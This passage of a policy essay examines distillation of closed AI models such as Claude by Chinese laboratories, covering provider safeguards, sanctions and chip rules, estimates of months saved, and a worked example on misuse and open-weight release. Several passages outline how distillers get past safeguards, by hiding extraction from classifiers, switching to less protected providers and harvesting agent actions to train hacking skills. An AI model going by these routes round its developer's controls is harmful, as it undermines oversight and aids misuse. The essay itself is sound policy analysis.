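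Anthropic can require customers to prove their identity if they appear to be reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. It also tries to identify the company behind a network of accounts so it can close them together. It shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace, and limits which accounts and models can reuse the hidden text. It uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract the reasoning, and other systems to look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI has taken similar steps, including stricter controls on new accounts and checks that withhold answers that might reveal hidden reasoning.

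These measures also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag less than 0.1 per cent of what they check. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. An innocent customer may therefore have to pay for a request that Claude never answered. Anthropic also loses revenue, since the networks it turned away had been paying for trillions of tokens.

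Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that "early evidence" suggested its new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this claim is based on a measurement that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

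No outsider has audited the figure, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. Suppose distillers used to extract 100 units of reasoning a month and Anthropic detected 90. If they now extract 30 but hide it better, and Anthropic detects only 5, its records will show a fall of 94 per cent when the true fall is 70 per cent.

The remaining exchanges could still be enough to train a model. If Alibaba's campaign had been 90 to 99 per cent smaller, it would still have produced 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges, more than DeepSeek needed to train its R1 student models. Losing the reasoning traces probably matters more than the drop in exchanges, but a distiller can still collect finished answers.

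### Moving to less protected models

Distillation of Claude may fall by more than distillation overall, because developers can switch to other companies' models. If a developer that once collected 100 units of data from Claude now collects 5 from Claude and 60 from another company's model, its data from Claude has fallen by 95 per cent but its total supply by only 35 per cent.

Developers do seem to have switched to distilling other models. Z.ai's switch away from Fable is the best-documented case, although only Anthropic has described it. The Information's sources said that Anthropic's tighter protections pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered weaker. According to an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations, the company had also begun distilling Google and Meta models by late November because data from Anthropic and OpenAI had become hard to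 get.

That person described distillation as a normal part of Moonshot's work, important enough that safeguards against it slowed development, which conflicts with the impression the company gives in public. Another unnamed source said increasingly effective safeguards had helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, which Z.ai had planned to release in November. Both claims are valuable because they come from people apparently close to the Chinese companies rather than from their American competitors, but Reuters did not name the sources and neither company immediately responded.

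If the delays are real, the safeguards have done more than move distillation from one provider to another. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026) that he expected the safeguards to slow the updates between major releases, which depend heavily on post-training, but that limits on computing power would have a greater effect on the next flagship models. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in late November, building on a model it already had.

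### What governments have done

The American government has made accusations and threats over distillation, but its most concrete recent measure concerns chips. In an April 2026 White House memo reported by ASIS International, Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale distillation. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert distillation amounted to theft. American companies generally need a licence to sell controlled technology to a listed company, so a designation could cut a Chinese developer off from American chips.

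Some members of Congress wanted to write penalties into law. In June, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, planned to amend the annual defence bill to blacklist or sanction Chinese companies found to have improperly used American models' outputs to train competitors. A related House bill from Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Sydney Kamlager-Dove was also a candidate for inclusion in the defence bill.

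Anthropic's June letter asked Congress for such penalties, tighter chip controls and easier information sharing among American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already exchange some information about distillation, but Anthropic believes competition law limits what they can tell one another. More sharing would make it harder for a banned developer to resume with another provider. Penalties could work even where technical defences fail, but officials would first have to decide who was responsible, and most of the evidence would come from the accused company's competitors.

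A chip rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some operators that already provide such services must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The rule applies whether or not a customer distils American models, but it could limit distillation because a developer needs chips to train on the answers it has collected.

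Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its computing power abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to that computing power entirely. The lag between open and closed models might then grow for reasons that have little to do with distillation, which would make it hard to tell how much the safeguards had contributed.

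Distillation was still causing friction before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. By then, Chinese developers had asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs.

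## What distillation does to the case for closed models

The evidence does not support premise 5 as an absolute claim. Under that premise, a closed model's dangerous abilities cannot be learned from its outputs, so nobody can distil an equally capable copy without the safeguards. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy hacking skills from Claude Fable but collected them from a model with weaker safeguards. Kaunismaa and colleagues also made a student model more dangerous by training it on harmless-looking answers.

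The case for closed models is easier to defend if it assumes only that closure delays copies. If a copy takes long enough to appear, defenders can still use the time, even if the copy eventually matches the original. How much distillation weakens this case depends on how many months it saves a rival.

### Three routes to an open equivalent

An open-weight model can match a closed one because another developer built it independently or distilled it from the closed model, or because someone stole the closed model's weights and published them.

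Keeping weights private does little to prevent independent work, which includes learning from other companies' ideas. Researchers change jobs, read papers and try harder once they know something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, although little information about it was public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that the leading companies pay a premium for the newest training datasets, which sellers often offer more widely and for much less some months later.

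The computation needed to reach a given ability also keeps falling. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it falls 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one combines the data. At the lower rate, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could train an equally good model a year later. But some of the models behind these figures may have benefited from distillation, so the figures may overstate what developers can do without it.

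Stealing a closed model's weights is the fastest way to obtain its abilities, because the thief gets all of them at once. Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that distillation cannot steal a whole model, though it can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks smuggling out several terabytes of weights would be difficult but possible.

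The actual thefts she lists were of other things. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. A former Google employee was convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies.

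Distillation shortens the time that closure gives defenders only by the months it saves a rival in building an equal open model. If the rival would have needed ten months without distillation and needs five with it, defenders lose five months. If the rival would have needed only six months without it, defenders lose one month.

The lags researchers have measured already include the effects of distillation. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in cyber ability while Chinese developers were training on American models' outputs. Without distillation, the lag might have been longer.

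### How many months distillation saves

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk, IFP started with the top American companies' advantage in AI computing power, which is about 16 times that of Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how abilities have improved with computing power in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.

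80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Regaining 6.5 months is then equivalent to two doublings, or four times the computing power.

| Source | Estimate | Months saved by distillation |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, reported by ChinaTalk | Distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead | About 6.5 |
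| Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington | A gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation | Just under 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Distillation may reduce the computing power needed several-fold | About 5, if "several-fold" means threefold and IFP's rate is right |
| Tom's Hardware | The gap may grow from three to six months to about nine | 3 to 6, but partly because of chip controls |

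Khan's estimate appears in Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, and the last row comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Epoch AI did not give a number of months, so its row is a rough conversion.

The evidence behind these numbers is less consistent than the numbers look. IFP's result depends heavily on how long a 16-fold advantage would last. At MIRI's faster rate of 60-fold a year, it would last only about eight months. Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, so all forms of catching up combined would have saved them only about a month and a half.

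IFP's calculation also leaves out the other ways of catching up. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 gives almost exactly the gap that researchers observe, as if borrowed ideas and cheaper data had saved no time. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that following the Americans saves more than 6.5 months in total.

Epoch AI calls its own evidence "patchy". Some of it comes from Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data. Its developers used other methods besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The savings also vary by subject. For example, the models DeepSeek distilled from R1 gained far more in maths than in science.

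In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that people exaggerate the effect of distillation. He works at Zyphra, an AI developer that uses distillation. He says the big improvements come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which a model practises on its own attempts and distilled data doesn't help. In his view, distillation mainly gives the model a good enough start for this practice to work. A developer without it could have a model try each problem many times, train it on the attempts that succeeded, and repeat. DeepSeek also trained an early reasoning model with no examples of reasoning to start from, though the method was less efficient.

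Hindustan Times takes the opposite view of reinforcement learning. It reports that American companies now use more than half their computing power for it and related methods, and that distillation lets a rival copy the resulting skills without paying for all that training. Both accounts could be partly right, because a rival can copy what the teacher model has already learned but has to do its own training to go further.

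Distillation also doesn't always work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that researchers have often found that training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly makes the student model worse. Anthropic, which has campaigned against distillation, also credits talent and loopholes in chip controls for Chinese developers' progress.

This evidence is consistent with distillation saving anywhere from one to six months, but nobody has measured the saving directly. The estimates also concern the general ability of Chinese models, so the saving for hacking or biology could be quite different.

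### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that criminals make 100 serious attempts a month to misuse a new closed model, and its developer's controls block 90 of them. Without distillation, an equally capable open model appears after ten months, and every attacker switches to it at once.

Keeping the weights closed stops 900 attempts in those ten months, but only 450 if distillation reduces the lag to five months. The table shows the results with worse controls.

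| Share blocked | Stopped with a 10-month lag | Stopped with a 5-month lag | Lost to distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 450 | 450 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Distillation halves the benefit in every row, so the loss is larger in absolute terms for developers with good controls. If controls block only 10 per cent of attempts, keeping the weights closed prevents little misuse even if nobody distils the model. Raising that share to 50 per cent would stop 250 attempts despite distillation, while ending distillation completely would stop only 100.

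Now suppose defenders need eight months to repair the software that the model can attack. With a ten-month lag, they finish two months before the open model appears. But with a five-month lag, attackers can use the open model without the developer's controls for three months before the repairs are finished, which is enough time for 300 attempts. If the developer had published the weights on the first day, attackers would have had all eight months.

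The result depends heavily on the estimate of how much time distillation saves. If it saves only two months, the lag is eight months, closure stops 720 attempts, and the repairs are ready just in time. If a danger takes three years to prepare for, as might be true in biology, defenders would be 26 months late with a ten-month lag and 31 months late with a five-month lag.

Real attackers would not all switch on the same day, partly because many could not run the new model. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's finding that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below the top model. Attackers could instead use a hosted copy, though the host might notice them.

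The example also uses a different kind of lag from most measurements. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level from how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. Researchers usually measure the first, but defenders need to know the second. The two differ if open and closed models improve at different speeds. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, an open model equal to the best closed model of 4.4 months ago would reach today's closed level in about three months.

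### When the dangerous ability takes longer to copy

A closed model's safeguards might delay the copying of a dangerous ability even if they do not stop distillation in general. In the example, suppose distillation produces an open model that matches the closed model's general ability after five months but takes eight months to match its hacking ability, because the closed model's classifiers blocked answers about hacking. Keeping the model closed then stops 720 hacking attempts instead of 450, and defenders have the eight months they need.

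Z.ai's failure with Fable suggests that this can happen. But classifiers have to let ordinary programming through, and programming is much of the skill of hacking. ChinaTalk notes that a developer using Claude for programming can see each action it takes, such as editing a file or running a test, even when Anthropic hides the reasoning. A rival can collect these actions and the finished code, train its own model on the examples that pass their tests, and continue with its own reinforcement learning. It can then give the model hacking challenges in which a program automatically checks whether an attack worked.

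The student might therefore learn to program from the closed model and to hack from its own practice. Blocking the closed model's answers about hacking would slow the second stage but not prevent it. The White House claims that models built this way do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, says this is no longer consistently true and cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

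In biology, a computer cannot check most answers so easily, so a rival should find it harder to replace what the classifiers block. But Kimi K2.5 matched closed models released about two months earlier on written tests of dangerous knowledge. Its developer may have got that knowledge from scientific papers, which no AI company's classifier can block.

### What people conclude

One response is to accept that keeping a model closed only delays others from getting its capabilities, and to use the delay to strengthen defences. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese developers to match the most worrying American models about six months later. If that is right, patching software and screening DNA orders better would help however the equivalent model was made. But six months is too short for much of the work in biology, and open-source maintainers already have a large backlog of repairs. Investment in defence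 therefore doesn't help much if it starts only when the closed model appears.

People who think public access itself exposes closed models to distillation want developers to restrict their strongest models further. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could keep these models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers, leaving rivals with less to distil. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from. The gap between American and Chinese models might then stay about the same, and attackers would get access to both the closed models and their copies later.

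This would also exclude many defenders, and it could leave the public knowing less about the most powerful models, which companies would keep using for their own research. Toner warns that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She wants them to disclose test results and how much they use AI to automate AI research, and says this would give away few trade secrets. A company that restricts access could still publish its test results, and would need to do so to keep the public informed.

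Amodei and Anthropic want to deter distillation and limit China's supply of chips. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, notes that these measures work together because large-scale distillation also needs chips. IAPS also wants an American standards agency to write a guide for smaller model providers and cloud companies, which may not know how to detect distillers.

Just Security proposes three stages of penalties for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The United States would first restrict exports to them, then sanction the people and proxy services involved, and finally block the companies' assets and dealings if they did not stop. Just Security acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, and that other Chinese companies have avoided US export restrictions by setting up new subsidiaries within weeks.

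Chinese developers might become stronger competitors if they had to manage without the outputs of American models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase, he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to overtake the leader. Penalties for distillation would push other companies toward independent work too. Because that work is slower, penalties could still be worth it for preventing misuse in the next year or two, but they are a weaker way to preserve a lasting lead.

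Toner adds that focusing narrowly on distillation could distract from theft, which would give a rival much more than distillation would. She therefore prefers measures that help against several threats, such as sharing information about attackers.

Sceptics see the alarm about distillation as a way to protect commercial interests. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets American policy as an attempt to keep AI access and competition in line with American interests. Beren argues that Western companies do something similar to distillation when they pay experts to solve problems and write out their reasoning, then train models on the result. The comparison fairly describes how the models learn, but those experts are paid for their answers and know what the answers are for.

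*America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how Western companies lawfully build on Chinese open models that may have been distilled from American closed ones. Sequoia, which has a commercial interest in the matter, would like Western developers to be able to distill the American models directly. This could make the competition fairer, but an open model distilled with permission could be just as useful to a criminal as one distilled without it.

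The best reply to the sceptics is that Anthropic's warnings about distilled models helping criminals could be true even if it makes them to protect its sales. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillers may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. But losing customers to a cheaper copy could cost more, so that loss is weak evidence of the company's motives.

### Selling a model that others can copy

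Anthropic and OpenAI argue that their safeguards make their models safe enough to sell to the public. They also argue that rivals can use those models' outputs to build capable models without the safeguards, which is difficult to reconcile with the first claim.

They are consistent if the safeguards keep dangerous abilities out of the outputs and rivals copy only harmless ones. In that case, distillation would be mainly a problem of competition and state power, and much less of a reason to expect more criminal misuse. But if ordinary answers about programming are enough to help a rival build a good hacking model, distillation is a serious misuse problem, and selling public access to the original model is part of the cause.

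In the worked example, the developer's controls block 90 per cent of attempts on its own service, so without distillation, 100 of the 1,000 attempts over ten months get through. If a distilled open copy appears after five months, 550 get through. Closure would then have stopped only 45 per cent of all attempts, even though the developer could truthfully report that it blocked 90 per cent of those on its own service.

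A distilled copy can also raise the baseline against which a new model's marginal risk is measured. Wildeford and Bearman warn in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that American companies may then release their own models with fewer restrictions. Wildeford and Bearman favour sanctions on the distillers but concede that the size of distillation's effect is unclear and disputed.

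Selling the model could still be the right decision, because the benefit to users such as defenders and researchers may outweigh the risk of a copy. But a developer that believes its own warnings should include that risk when it decides who gets access. It could hire a team to collect the model's answers through ordinary accounts, with all safeguards on, and train the best available open model on those answers. Comparing the open model's hacking and biology scores before and after training would show how much the answers add. A rival with more data and computing power might achieve a larger gain, so the result would be a minimum. If the gain were large, the developer could strengthen the classifiers or limit the model to vetted customers before launch.

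### Whether distillation is a reason to publish weights

Distillation weakens one argument against open release, that keeping weights private withholds dangerous abilities from attackers for a long time, but it does not make publishing the weights safer. In the worked example, keeping the model closed stops 450 attempts even with distillation, while publishing it on the first day stops none. A rival also needs time to collect the model's outputs and train on them, so defenders get a short delay even if the copying is fast.

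The case for publishing a closed model's weights can grow stronger once an equally capable copy is available. Keeping the weights private then prevents little further misuse, while publishing them would still let outsiders study the model and run it themselves. The case may also be stronger before then if a copy is only a few weeks away and defenders could do little in that time. People who care a great deal about competition or political independence might accept publication even if a copy is further off.

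This reasoning is safest when the copy already exists. If a developer publishes the weights because it expects a copy, it is certain to lose the delay, but the copy might have come late or been worse at hacking than the original. Publication would also make it easier to distil the original into small models that attackers can run at home.
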